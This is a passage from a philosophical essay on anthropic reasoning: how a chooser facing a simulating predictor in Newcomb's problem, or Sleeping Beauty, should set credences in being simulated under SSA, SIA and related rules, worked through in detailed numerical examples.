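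The main reason for caution is that the 10,000 in the desk example comes entirely from made-up figures for what simulators want to watch, and nobody has better ones. Turchin and colleagues also note that people tend to overestimate how unusual their position is. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, adds that someone with a dull life could easily be part of a whole-world simulation run for the sake of more interesting people.

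### Runs, people and time

Even if short runs are very common, they may contain only a small part of simulated experience. Suppose simulators spend a millionth of their computing power on ten-minute simulations of one person, and the rest on complete human histories. With Bostrom's figures for people and lifespans, there would be about 250 billion short runs for every complete history.

| What one counts | Ten-minute runs | Complete history |
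|---|---|---|
| Runs | 250 billion | 1 |
| People | 250 billion | 100 billion |
| Experienced time | About 5 million years | 5 trillion years |

Almost every run is short, and about five in seven simulated lives are short. But the short runs contain only about a millionth of the experienced time, because they get only a millionth of the computing power.

Short simulations could contain most simulated experience if simulators devote more total computation to them than to long ones. In one of Pieri's two models, a simulation that takes ten times as much computation is a tenth as common. If simulations differ only in length, those of each length then contain the same total experience. He notes that the processor time of ordinary programs on UNIX computers follows roughly this pattern. In his other model, a simulation that takes a thousandth of the computation is about 10³² times as common, so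 short simulations would also contain almost all the experience. Pieri considers both models unrealistic and expects the truth to lie between them. That range is too wide to show whether most simulated experience takes place in short or long simulations.

Turchin and colleagues also suggest that a mind's weight in the count should be proportional to the energy its computation uses. A computer running a mind could in principle be split into two thinner computers, each running the same mind on half the energy, and it would be strange if this doubled the chance of being that mind. If they are right, simulators can't increase the total weight of simulated minds by spreading the same energy over more runs. Short runs would have a large share of the weight only if they used a large share of the energy.

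### Can someone inside a simulation know how long it will last?

The arguments about purpose depend on guesses about what simulators want. Simulators might be historians who stop a simulation as soon as they have their answer, or they might leave simulations running after losing interest in them. Turchin and colleagues call simulations left running in this way "abandoned simulations". They also mention reversible computing, which might allow a finite amount of energy to power a simulation for ever.

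We can still draw a more modest conclusion despite this ignorance. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that if we are simulated, we should give significant credence to the simulation being small or brief. He is replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks life in a simulation wouldn't be too bad. Schwitzgebel worries that our existence would depend on contingencies we can't easily assess or control. One can share that worry without believing that most simulations are brief.

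Thomas points out that someone in a simulation has no experience of the world outside it, and so has little information about how many simulations that world's inhabitants run. The simulated person's knowledge of computers, history and human curiosity comes from inside the simulation, and the outside world may be different.

Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the outside world permits simulations and his third possibility is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computing is sound and his original reasoning applies. Either way, at least one of the three possibilities holds. But this doesn't help us estimate how long a simulation will last. Someone who learns only that they are in a simulation can infer that somebody was able to build it, but not when the builder will turn it off.

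Thomas repairs the argument differently. He starts by supposing that he is not simulated, so that he can trust his ordinary evidence, and asks how many simulated people there would be for each unsimulated one. Suppose the answer is none with probability 0.9, and 100 with probability 0.1. The expected ratio is then 10 to 1. To get from there to the odds that he is simulated, he compares three cases:

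1. He is unsimulated and there are no simulated people. Give this a weight of 9.
2. He is unsimulated and there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. Given that he is unsimulated, this is a ninth as likely as there being none, so its weight is 1.
3. The ratio is again 100 to 1, but he is one of the simulated people. This is 100 times as likely as being unsimulated in the same world, so its weight is 100.

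The odds that he is simulated are therefore at least 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, which is the expected ratio. He says "at least" because the comparison may leave out other ways of being simulated.

Someone could apply the same approach to duration by supposing that we are not simulated and estimating how many short simulations our descendants would run, which would at least be a question about a world we can observe. But Thomas notes that when a person can have a property at some times and not at others, frequencies must be weighted by time. So a large number of short simulations wouldn't be enough, and the estimate would again depend on their share of the computing power.

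Finding simulations in our own world wouldn't settle the question either. Greene holds that people who are about to switch on simulations of their ancestors should conclude that they are probably simulated themselves. Thomas disagrees. Suppose people in the original world run 100 simulated worlds, people in each of those run another 100, and nobody in those last worlds runs any. About 99% of all worlds then contain no simulations, so finding some could be evidence that one's own world is the original. Finding many ten-minute simulations would show that somebody wants to run them, but not that we are in one.

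### Memories of a past that never happened

An adult in a ten-minute simulation needs decades of memories from the first moment, and the simulators must either make them up or copy them from somewhere. If the simulators made up the memories, the person never read Bostrom and never learned how much computing power a brain needs. But the case for short simulations relies on facts that the person seems to remember learning. If the argument convinces the person that they came into existence a few minutes ago, they lose their grounds for believing its premises.

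Thomas cites several philosophers who make similar complaints about the simulation argument in general, under names such as "selective skepticism" and "epistemic instability". The complaint is stronger for very short simulations, because a person in a simulation that has been running for centuries at least has real memories of going to school there. It shows that one can't use an apparently normal life history to become highly confident that the history never happened. It doesn't show that nobody's memories are invented, since a person with invented memories would reason the same way and be wrong about their own past.

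A defender might say that our evidence consists only of how the past seems to us. Thomas considers a similar reply about the size of the universe. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, but a simulator would probably build only the inhabited part and make the rest look right. If we know that the universe is vast, then, we have strong evidence that we aren't simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that we may know only that it appears vast. A defender could likewise say that we know only that we appear to have lived through last year. A ten-minute simulation would then remain possible, but the defender would still have to explain why our apparent memories are good evidence about the computing power of future civilisations.

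A predictor's copy mostly avoids this problem. The predictor takes the copy's memories from a scan of a real person, so the childhood, the education and the evidence about how predictors work are all real. The copy didn't live through those events itself, but what it remembers about the world is still true. If the real agent had good reason to believe that this predictor simulates people and stops at the choice, the copy has the same reason, and that reason is no weaker once the copy concludes that it may be a copy.

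Some of the simulated agent's most recent memories may be false. If the simulation starts in front of the boxes, the predictor has to invent the memory of walking into the room, because the real agent hasn't done that yet. An agent who first learned about the predictor's methods from a notice on the wall of that room would have to trust that the simulated notice was accurate.

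## Which moments should a reasoner expect to occupy if simulations stop early?

Simulations that stop at the choice contain very little of all the experience there is, so someone with no idea which moment of their life they were in should think it very unlikely that they are in one. An agent in front of the boxes can't draw the same conclusion from that small share, because it knows that it is deciding.

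### A whole life and a decision window

Suppose the decision window lasts D minutes, the rest of the real chooser's life lasts O minutes, and the predictor runs n simulations that cover only the window. The simulated choosers remember the real chooser's earlier life but didn't live through it, so those minutes count once. There are (n + 1)D + O minutes of experience in total, and nD of them are simulated, so the simulated share of all moments is nD/((n + 1)D + O). Inside the window, every chooser has the same D minutes, so D cancels and the simulated share is n/(n + 1).

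With D = 10 and O = 990, the two shares are very different:

| Simulations | Simulated share of all moments | Simulated share of window moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/1,010, about 1% | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1,000/2,000, or 1/2 | 100/101, about 99% |
| 1,000 | 10,000/11,000, about 91% | 1,000/1,001, about 99.9% |

The figures in each row are consistent. With one simulation, 20 of the 1,010 minutes fall inside the window, and half of those are simulated. Before you know anything about the present moment, you have a 20/1,010 chance of being in the window and, if you are in it, a 1/2 chance of being simulated. Multiplying these gives about a 1% chance that you are in a simulation. Once you see the boxes, you know you are in the window, so the chance becomes 1/2.

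An 80-year life has about 42 million minutes, so one ten-minute simulation accounts for roughly one moment in 4 million. The predictor would need to run about 4.2 million simulations before half of all moments were simulated. But within the ten minutes that the simulation covers, half of the moments are simulated even with a single run. So the simulation's short length gives no reassurance to an agent who is still deliberating.

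An agent's credence in being simulated can change as it deliberates if it has a clock. Suppose the agent has ten minutes to choose, and a predictor starts the simulation halfway through, giving the simulated agent false memories of the first five minutes. An agent who knows this and sees that only three minutes have passed can be sure it is real. After seven minutes, its credence in being simulated should be 1/2.

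These counts use experienced time, not time on the predictor's clock. The choosers have the same thoughts however fast the simulation runs, so it is hard to see why its speed should make either of them more confident of being real. A simulation that runs 120 times faster than real time gets through a ten-minute window in five seconds. If you counted seconds on the predictor's clock, the simulated share of the window would be 5/605, or less than 1%, and a faster computer would make it even smaller.

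### When the predictor may not have simulated anyone

In the cases so far, the agent has known how many simulations there are. In Cooper and colleagues' case it doesn't, because their 75%-accurate predictor simulates the agent only if a coin lands Tails and otherwise fills the box at random. Thirding gave a credence of 1/3 in being simulated in that case, and halfing gave 1/4.

Repeating the game doesn't show whether the probability of being simulated should be 1/3 or 1/4. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that Sleeping Beauty gets different long-run frequencies depending on whether she counts awakenings or trials. Here, too, the frequency depends on what is counted. In 1,000 games there will be 1,000 real choosers and about 500 simulated ones, so about a third of all choosers are simulated. But the simulated share within each game is 0 in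 about half the games and 1/2 in the rest, which averages about 1/4.

The agent also can't assign a credence from the predictor's accuracy alone, and has to know something about how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent, but a quarter of the time does the opposite of what the result suggests. It is still right 75% of the time, whichever option the agent takes, but now the agent knows that there is a simulation, so both rules give 1/2. Cooper and colleagues note that adding a simulation that the predictor ignores changes the number of choosers but not the forecast.

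With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, the difference between a 1/4 and a 1/3 probability of being simulated does not affect the choice. It does if the box holds $400,000 and both the simulated and the real chooser care only about what the real one receives. A policy of one-boxing then yields $750,000 on average, and a policy of two-boxing yields $650,000. For a follower of CDT, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the real payoff if the agent is simulated and loses $400,000 if it is real. A thirder expects to gain about $67,000 by one-boxing, so it takes one box. A halfer expects to lose $50,000 by one-boxing, so it takes both.

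The agent's decision theory matters as well as its rule of credence. Each combination has a largest transparent amount at which the agent will still take one box:

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $333,333 | $500,000 |
| EDT | $500,000 | $666,667 |

One-boxing is the better policy up to $500,000, so CDT works well with thirding and EDT with halfing. A thirder who follows EDT gives too much weight to Tails, because she counts its two choosers separately and also treats their choices as one. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study the same pairings in games where a player forgets earlier moves, though they pair EDT with "double halving". Under double halving, Beauty's credence in Heads stays at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday. Armstrong also observes that an evidential reasoner with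 SSA generally acts like a causal one with SIA. Good results are therefore an argument for thirding only if you have already accepted CDT.

### Why the stopping point matters under SSA but not SIA

The calculation for the 75%-accurate predictor has so far counted choosers, and a chooser counts once however long they exist. Suppose instead that you apply the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to moments, and that your reference class contains every moment of the real chooser's life and of any simulation. The window again lasts 10 minutes out of a life of 1,000. If the simulation stops at the choice, the calculation goes like this:

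1. On Heads, there are 1,000 minutes of experience, and 10 of them are in the window. The share that matches your situation is 1/100.
2. On Tails, the simulation adds 10 minutes, all in the window. The matching share is 20/1,010, or 2/101.
3. The coin is fair, so your credence in Tails is 2/101 divided by the sum of 1/100 and 2/101. That is 200/301, or about 0.664.
4. Half of the window minutes on Tails are simulated, so your credence in being simulated is 100/301, or about 0.332.

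Now suppose the predictor duplicates the agent's whole life. On Tails there are 2,000 minutes, 20 of them in the window, so the matching share is 1/100, just as on Heads. Finding yourself in front of the boxes is then no evidence about the coin, so your credence in Tails stays at 1/2 and your credence in being simulated is 1/4.

If you also accept the self-indication assumption (SIA), you compare the number of matching minutes, not their share. Heads has 10 and Tails has 20, whatever happens after the choice, so your credence in Tails is 2/3 and your credence in being simulated is 1/3 in both cases.

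Under SSA, the stopping point matters because it determines which moments the simulation adds to the reference class. A run that stops at the choice adds only moments inside the window, which nearly doubles the share of moments that look like yours. A whole simulated life adds 990 minutes outside the window for every 10 inside it, so the share stays the same. Under SIA, the minutes outside the window have no effect because you already know you are not in any of them.

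The difference is small with one simulation, but it grows if the predictor runs more of them on Tails:

| Rule | Runs on Tails | Credence in being simulated if runs stop at the choice | Credence if runs last a whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SSA over whole lives | 1 | 0.332 | 1/4 |
| SSA over window moments | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| SIA | 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| SSA over whole lives | 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.4995 |
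| SSA over window moments | 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

If there are a thousand runs and they stop early, an agent who applies SSA to whole lives is almost certain that it is simulated. The agent gives this a probability of about one half if the runs don't stop early.

For a single run, one formula gives all the SSA values. Let B be the number of minutes in the reference class that exist however the coin lands, and S the number that the simulation adds. The matching share is D/B on Heads and 2D/(B + S) on Tails, and half of the Tails share is simulated. The credence in being simulated is therefore B/(3B + S), which is close to 1/3 when S is tiny compared with B and 1/4 when S equals B.

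The formula shows that the agent needs only a rough idea of when the run stops. In a life of 42 million minutes, it makes no noticeable difference whether the predictor stops the run when the agent's hand first moves or the next morning. Even a run that lasts half a lifetime only lowers the credence to about 0.286. An agent who is 80% confident that the run stops at the choice, and otherwise expects a whole simulated life, has a credence of about 0.320 in the 1,000-minute example.

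This version of SSA also has the awkward consequence that a program must treat its owner's plans for the real program as evidence about how the predictor's coin landed, even though the plans and the coin are unconnected. For example, if a program starts running when the decision window opens and its owner will delete it ten minutes after the choice, B is 20 and S is 10, so the program's credence in being simulated is 2/7, or about 0.286. If the owner decides to keep the program for a year, that credence rises to almost exactly 1/3.

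### Which moments belong in the reference class?

Someone who accepts SSA can avoid this by choosing a different reference class. If the class contains only window moments, B and S are both 10 and the answer is 1/4, wherever the simulation stops. If it contains every moment of every human life, B is so large that the answer is practically 1/3 and the stopping point hardly matters. In this example, the stopping point noticeably affects the answer only if the class includes life outside the window but is small enough that one simulated life would be a sizeable part of it.

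Neal argues against the narrow class by giving Sleeping Beauty a companion, the Prince. The experimenters wake him on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and he doesn't know which day it is either. When the Prince wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should give Heads a credence of 1/3, since she is awake on only one of his two days if the coin landed Heads and on both if it landed Tails. Beauty has the same information as the Prince and can follow his reasoning, so it would be odd for her to insist on 1/2.

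We can give the agent in Newcomb's problem a companion too. The predictor always simulates the companion in a room with two boxes, but simulates the agent beside the companion only on Tails. The real agent and the real companion always sit together. A companion who finds the agent there should have a credence of 2/3 in Tails and 1/3 in both of them being simulated. An agent whose reference class contains only its own window moments would have a credence of 1/4 in both of them being simulated, even though it has the same evidence as the companion.

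They agree if both use a class that contains the window moments of both. B is then 30 and S is 10, and the credence in being simulated is 3/10. But that number depends on how many companions there are, and it gets closer to 1/3 as more are added. Neal finds the same with Beauty and the Prince. Their shared class gives Heads a credence of 2/5, which falls to about 1/3 if they include all human wakings.

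He then asks whether it would matter if the Prince were behind a curtain, or absent altogether. A halfer can say that it would, because the Prince sometimes wakes alone and so learns something when he finds Beauty awake, whereas Beauty could never have found herself asleep. The companion argument shows that a halfer must accept either that people who share all their evidence can disagree or that a person's credence changes depending on who is with them. These are real drawbacks, but some halfers may prefer them to the enormous confidence that SIA gives to theories with many observers.

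Neal also offers a case without memory loss or copying. A sailor tosses a coin. On Tails, he has a child with each of two women in different ports. On Heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and don't know whether you have a half-sibling. Your mother was sure to have a child on Tails and had an even chance on Heads, so you should give Heads a credence of 1/3. The argument is persuasive partly because your mother existed either way and could have remained childless. A simulated chooser has no counterpart to the mother unless one adds the companion.

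Another argument for thirding works less well for a predictor than for Sleeping Beauty. Elga starts from what Beauty should believe if the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. They could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin, and her credence in Heads for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed should surely be 1/2. For her credence to be 1/2 after she rules out Tuesday, it must have been 1/3 before. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) reaches 1/3 by a separate route and counts the agreement in favour of Elga's reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, though, the chooser who is sure to exist comes last. The predictor can't postpone the toss, because it has to toss the coin and run any simulation before the real agent deliberates. A halfer who learns that they are the real chooser will still raise their credence in Heads from 1/2 to 2/3, which is odd, but less odd than it would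 be if the coin hadn't landed yet.

Perhaps a reasoner doesn't need a reference class at all. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik compares reference classes to the groups that forecasters use. To predict how long your marriage will last, you might look at all marriages in your country, then narrow the group to people of your age and education. You include people unlike you because you have too little information about people exactly like you, and with unlimited data you would keep narrowing the group. The agent in front of the boxes already knows how long each run lasts and who is in it, so by this reasoning it can ignore moments in which nobody is looking at two boxes.

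But narrowing the class to only the moments that match your evidence exactly creates a different problem for SSA. The matching share is then 1 under every hypothesis on which anybody has that evidence, so you can never learn anything from an observation that somebody was bound to make. In a universe large enough to contain a few badly misled experimenters, an experimenter could not use their result to choose between two theories of physics.

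In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of his book on anthropic reasoning, Bostrom suggests that an application is more rigorous the fewer assumptions it makes about the reference class. By that standard, the answer of 1/2 when one simulation is certain is rigorous, because any class that includes both choosers' window moments gives it. The answer of 0.332 is much less rigorous, because it requires the class to be exactly one person's life and its copies.

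### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal proposes using neither SSA nor SIA. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the fact that these memories are yours. For each hypothesis, you ask how likely it is that someone with exactly your memories exists.

An example shows why he insists on all the details. You take part in an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, and you think every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get Heads, Tails, Tails. If you consider only that some subject got this sequence, twenty subjects are about seven times as likely as one. The ratio is less than twenty because several people in a large group will probably get the sequence, and the extra ones add nothing. If you instead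 consider that somebody with your hair colour, schooling and taste in food got the sequence, the chance for each subject is tiny. The chance that such a person exists is then almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects, so twenty subjects are almost exactly twenty times as likely as one. You get the same answer by treating your own recruitment as evidence.

The method usually gives Sleeping Beauty a probability of 1/3 for Heads. If the coin lands Tails, her two awakenings will differ in small ways, such as her exact heart rate, or a fly that may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. There are therefore two chances on Tails for somebody to have exactly the experiences she is having now, and only one on Heads.

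The same goes for a human chooser and a slightly imperfect simulation. Their thoughts are similar enough to lead to the same choice but differ in detail, so Tails again provides two chances, and the agent's credence in Tails is 2/3. The agent splits that evenly between being the human and being the simulation, which gives a credence of 1/3 in being simulated. What happens after the choice doesn't affect these credences, because nobody travelling home has the experience of still deliberating.

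The answer changes if the simulation is an exact duplicate, as it can be for a program that gets no input from outside. The simulated program then has the same experiences as the real one, so Tails doesn't give those experiences a second chance to occur. The credence in Tails stays at 1/2, and splitting it evenly between being the real program and being the simulated one gives 1/4 to each.

The credence in being simulated varies continuously between these cases. Let c be the chance that one chooser has exactly the same experiences as the other. Tails makes your experiences 2 − c times as likely as Heads does, and the credence in being simulated is (2 − c)/(6 − 2c). Suppose the predictor independently picks a random digit, 0 or 1, for each room and displays it on the wall. For an otherwise exact copy, c is 1/2 and the credence is 3/10. With ten random digits in each room, c is 1/1,024 and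 the credence is almost 1/3.

This is hard to accept, because the digits have nothing to do with whether the predictor ran a simulation, and the program knew it would see some sequence. Neal avoids the difficulty for people by arguing that identical experiences may be impossible in principle, so we shouldn't trust our intuitions about them. That defence doesn't work for programs, which are routinely copied exactly. Full non-indexical conditioning is therefore a good argument for 1/3 when the agent is human, but a much less convincing one for 1/4 when it is a program.

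Tomasik raises another problem, which is that in a large enough universe, someone with your exact memories exists however any particular coin lands. Every hypothesis then gives your evidence a probability of 1, so the method leaves your credences unchanged. He suggests spreading your credence evenly over all the agents you can't tell yourself apart from. If many copies of you are each facing a predictor and a coin, about half the coins have landed Tails, and a third of the copies are simulated. Your credence that you are simulated is then 1/3 whichever rule you prefer, because you are only working out where you are in a world that contains both outcomes. Halfers and thirders disagree about the 75%-accurate predictor only if the game happens once or rarely.

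Tomasik adds that an agent might have data that would distinguish it from a counterpart but lack the time to work this out, which would make the two indistinguishable for practical purposes. This could easily happen in a ten-minute decision window. A simulated room might contain an error that an expert could find in a week, but an agent with ten minutes to decide still couldn't tell whether its room was simulated.

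*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) suggests that philosophers still disagree about Sleeping Beauty partly because every known approach leads to paradoxical conclusions. The practical disagreement is narrower for a human agent facing a predictor that may have run one short simulation. Thirding, full non-indexical conditioning, and SSA with a reference class that covers a whole life or more all give about 1/3. Getting 1/4 requires counting only choosers or only window moments.

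### A stopping rule that depends on the choice

In all these cases the predictor decides how many simulations to run without looking at what the choosers do. This can change when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor then has to predict two choices, because an agent might take one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't.

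*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem* (Drescher 2022) compares several ways of running the simulations. The predictor can simulate both displays every time, which takes two runs. It can simulate only one display, but then it can't distinguish an agent who always takes one box from an agent who does so only on seeing the million. In the scheme Drescher calls "1.5 simulation", the predictor simulates one display and stops if the choice fits it, meaning the agent one-boxes on seeing the million or two-boxes on seeing an empty box. Otherwise it simulates the other display as well.

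Suppose that you are either an agent who always takes one box or an agent who always takes two, with equal probability, and that the predictor is equally likely to start with either display. That makes four cases, each with a probability of 1/4:

| Agent | Displays simulated, in order | Real display | Choosers who see the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Million | Million | One simulated, one real |
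| One-boxer | Empty, then million | Million | One simulated, one real |
| Two-boxer | Million, then empty | Empty | One simulated |
| Two-boxer | Empty | Empty | None |

When you look at the boxes and see the million, you could be in any of five positions, three of which are simulated. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives all five equal weight, so your credence in being simulated is 3/5.

If the reference class under SSA is all the choosers in the game, simulated and real, the four cases have two, three, three and two choosers. The shares who see the million are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which add up to 2. The shares who see the million and are also simulated are 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which add up to 7/6. Dividing 7/6 by 2 gives a chooser who sees the million a credence of 7/12, or about 0.583, that they are simulated.

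When the predictor always simulates both displays, there are three choosers in every case, so both rules give 2/3, as Drescher says. The rules give different answers in the 1.5 scheme because the number of choosers varies.

An agent who hasn't yet looked at the boxes gets the same two values for the probability of being simulated. The first run is enough half the time, so there are on average 1.5 simulations for each real chooser, which makes the simulated share 1.5/2.5, or 3/5. SSA instead averages the simulated share in a game with one run, 1/2, and in a game with two, 2/3, which gives 7/12. On these assumptions, seeing the million is evidence about what sort of agent you are, but not about whether you are simulated.

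The SSA credence still depends on the reference class. If the class contains only choosers who see the million, SSA gives 2/3, which is higher than the SIA credence. If it contains every moment of the choosers' lives, the credence again depends on when the simulations stop. With a 10-minute window in a 1,000-minute life, it is 0.5996 if each run stops at the choice and 7/12 (about 0.583) if each run lasts a whole life.

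Drescher points out that agents who already know which choice they are inclined to make will reason differently. In this scheme, an agent who is certain to take one box and sees it empty must be simulated, because the predictor never leaves the real box empty for such an agent. If the same agent sees the million, its credence in being simulated is 1/2, down from 3/5. Drescher worries that a one-boxer who grows more confident of being real may become tempted to two-box, which would undermine the inclination that produced the confidence. That effect is limited in this scheme because the agent's credence in being simulated doesn't fall below 1/2, however sure it is of one-boxing.

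Cooper and colleagues also allow the number of simulations to vary with the agent's policy, but in their model the policy is only evidence of that number, not a cause of it. In the 1.5 scheme, a simulated chooser who sees the million and takes both boxes causes the predictor to run another simulation, in which the chooser sees an empty box. If the predictor always starts by displaying the million, a committed one-boxer has one simulated counterpart and a committed two-boxer has two. Before looking at the boxes, the one-boxer should have a credence of 1/2 in being simulated, and the two-boxer 2/3.

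## Is experience that continues after a choice evidence of being outside the simulation?

Unlike an agent that is still deliberating, one that has taken its box, left the room and caught a bus home has some evidence that it is outside the simulation, because the predictor would probably have stopped a simulated chooser by then.

Let s be the agent's credence, when it chooses, that it is simulated, and let h be the chance that the predictor has since stopped any given simulation. The real chooser carries on in any case. That leaves three possibilities:

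1. The agent was a simulated chooser and the predictor has stopped the run. This had a probability of sh.
2. The agent is a simulated chooser and the run is still going. This had a probability of s(1 − h).
3. The agent is the real chooser. This had a probability of 1 − s.

An agent that is still having experiences can rule out the first possibility. The other two have a total probability of 1 − sh, so the agent's new credence in being simulated is s(1 − h)/(1 − sh).

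Suppose h is 0.99. With one simulation, s is 1/2, and the credence falls to 0.005/0.505, or about 1%. With 1,000 simulations, s is 1,000/1,001, and the credence falls to 10/11, or about 91%. It stays high because about ten simulated choosers are still running, compared with one real chooser.

| Chance that a run has stopped | New credence with 1 simulation | New credence with 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
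| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 9% |

Experience that continues after the choice multiplies the odds of being simulated by 1 − h, the chance that a given simulation is still running. If there were n simulations, the agent returns to even odds only when that chance has fallen to 1/n. An agent that started with a 1/3 or 1/4 probability of being simulated, because it didn't know whether there was a simulation, ends up at about 0.5% or 0.3% when h is 0.99.

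The value of h rises with time. A second after the choice, it may be quite low, because the predictor could be waiting to see whether the chooser goes back for the other box.

What the agent sees also matters. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that in the few simulations that last long enough for the chooser to open the box, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. A one-boxer who finds the million can be even more confident of being real, with a credence of only 0.5% in being simulated. If the box is empty, that credence rises to 1/3, because only 1% of real one-boxers find an empty box, compared with half of the simulated one-boxers who get to open it.

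### The chooser who never notices

A simulated chooser doesn't notice when it stops, so if you check after the choice, you can only find that you are still there. This can therefore seem to be no evidence that you are outside the simulation. Treating it as evidence would then be like the mistake of the fisherman in the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example, who uses a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

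Philosophers have mostly argued about this in connection with the fine-tuning of the universe. The constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow range that allows life, and some people take this as evidence of design or of many universes. Others reply that nobody could have observed constants that rule out observers. John Leslie answered with a story about a prisoner facing a firing squad of expert marksmen, who all fire and miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

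Elliott Sober argued that a selection effect of this kind makes the design argument unsound. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that Sober would also have to reject plainly correct inferences in ordinary cases, and traced the mistake to confusion about what to treat as background information. In the predictor's case, the chance of continuing is 1 for the real chooser and 0.01 for the simulated one. If you first add "I am still here" to your background information, both chances become 1, and continuing is no longer evidence that you are the real chooser. But you didn't know this when you chose, so it counts as new evidence.

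*The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (2025) argues that the objection from observation bias fails, while a LessWrong post, *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, uses first-person reasoning to defend the reply that Leslie attacked. An agent facing a predictor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it exists before the stopping point and can estimate its chance of surviving it. Nobody could make such an estimate before the constants of physics existed. The agent could write on its hand, "If I can read this tomorrow, I am probably real." In 1,000 games with one simulation each, about 1,010 agents will read that message the next day, and 1,000 of them will be real.

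Darren Bradley has raised a more technical version of the objection in the debate about Sleeping Beauty. We usually learn from evidence by conditionalisation, which means ruling out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scaling up the rest in proportion. Bradley suggests that this applies only when you are bound to make one of several possible discoveries. A chooser can discover that it has continued, but not that it has stopped. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) thinks a general ban on conditionalising in such cases is unwarranted. One proposed repair is to conditionalise on the fact that you learned something instead of on what you learned. That makes no difference here, because a chooser learns that it has continued if and only if it has.

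Ackermans gives an example where the ban leads to a bad result. You have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. If it landed Heads and today isn't June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds pass and you are still alive. Of the 60 equally likely combinations of date and coin, you survive in 31, and only one of those has Heads. Your credence in Heads should be 1/31, or about 3%. A rule that leaves it at 1/2 would also make you at least 50% confident that today is June 1, just because you are alive.

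Someone might instead hold that an exact duplicate and its original are a single being running in two places. That being was certain to continue, so its survival is no surprise. But once the simulation has stopped, the being is running only outside it.

### Was there a simulation at all?

When the prisoner survives, everyone in the prison yard learns something about the marksmen. But someone who watches the real agent leave the room learns nothing about the predictor, because the real agent always leaves. If the agent knows that the predictor always runs one simulation, it learns from continuing which chooser it is and nothing else about the world.

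It is less clear what the agent should conclude in the case from Cooper and colleagues, in which the predictor runs a simulation only if a coin lands Tails. Suppose that any simulation is certain to have stopped by now:

| | Real, Heads | Real, Tails | Simulated, Tails | Credence in Tails after continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

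The last column comes from removing the simulated position and scaling up the credences in the other two so that they sum to 1. The thirder's credence that the predictor ran a simulation falls from 2/3 to 1/2, the credence an onlooker would have in either outcome of a fair coin. The halfer's falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so a halfer whose experience continues thinks the predictor probably never ran a simulation.

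Sleeping Beauty faces the same problem when she learns that it is Monday. Elga (2000), a thirder, argues in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* that her credence in Heads then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. David Lewis replied in 2001 that it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a view called Lewisian halfing.

The difference affects what the agent should expect to find in the box. Suppose it has taken one box, left the room and not yet opened the box. If the coin landed Tails, the simulated agent also took one box, so the million is there. If it landed Heads, there is an even chance that the million is there. A thirder gives the million a probability of 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%, which matches the predictor's record. The Lewisian halfer gives it 1/3 + 1/3, or about 67%, despite knowing that they are about to open a real box and that three quarters of the one-boxers who do so find a million.

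This objection is stronger than one based on the long-run frequencies an agent might appeal to while still choosing, which depend on whether one counts choosers or games. Here the two counts agree, because exactly one person opens the real box in each game. Conditionalising on being real gives a credence of 1/2 in Heads only if the agent's credence in being real was exactly twice its credence in Heads. The thirder's initial credences of 2/3 and 1/3 meet this condition, but the halfer's credences of 3/4 and 1/2 do not.

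The error grows if the game is repeated. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, Meacham (2008) imagines "sadistic scientists" who may be creating brains in vats every second, each with experiences just like yours, and destroying them half a second later. On Lewis's approach, your credence that these scientists exist doesn't change when they create the brains, but you divide it between being yourself and being one of the brains. When the brains are gone, you lose the share you gave to being a brain. With one brain at a time, your odds that the scientists exist halve every second. If you began at even odds, they are 1,024 to 1 against after ten seconds.

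Suppose a single coin toss settles whether the predictor simulates all ten of an agent's choices in a day, stopping each run at the choice. By evening, the Lewisian halfer is just as sure that there were no simulations. Meacham adds that an enemy could announce exactly when she would create and destroy the brains, and you could watch her do it, but with enough brains you wouldn't believe what you saw.

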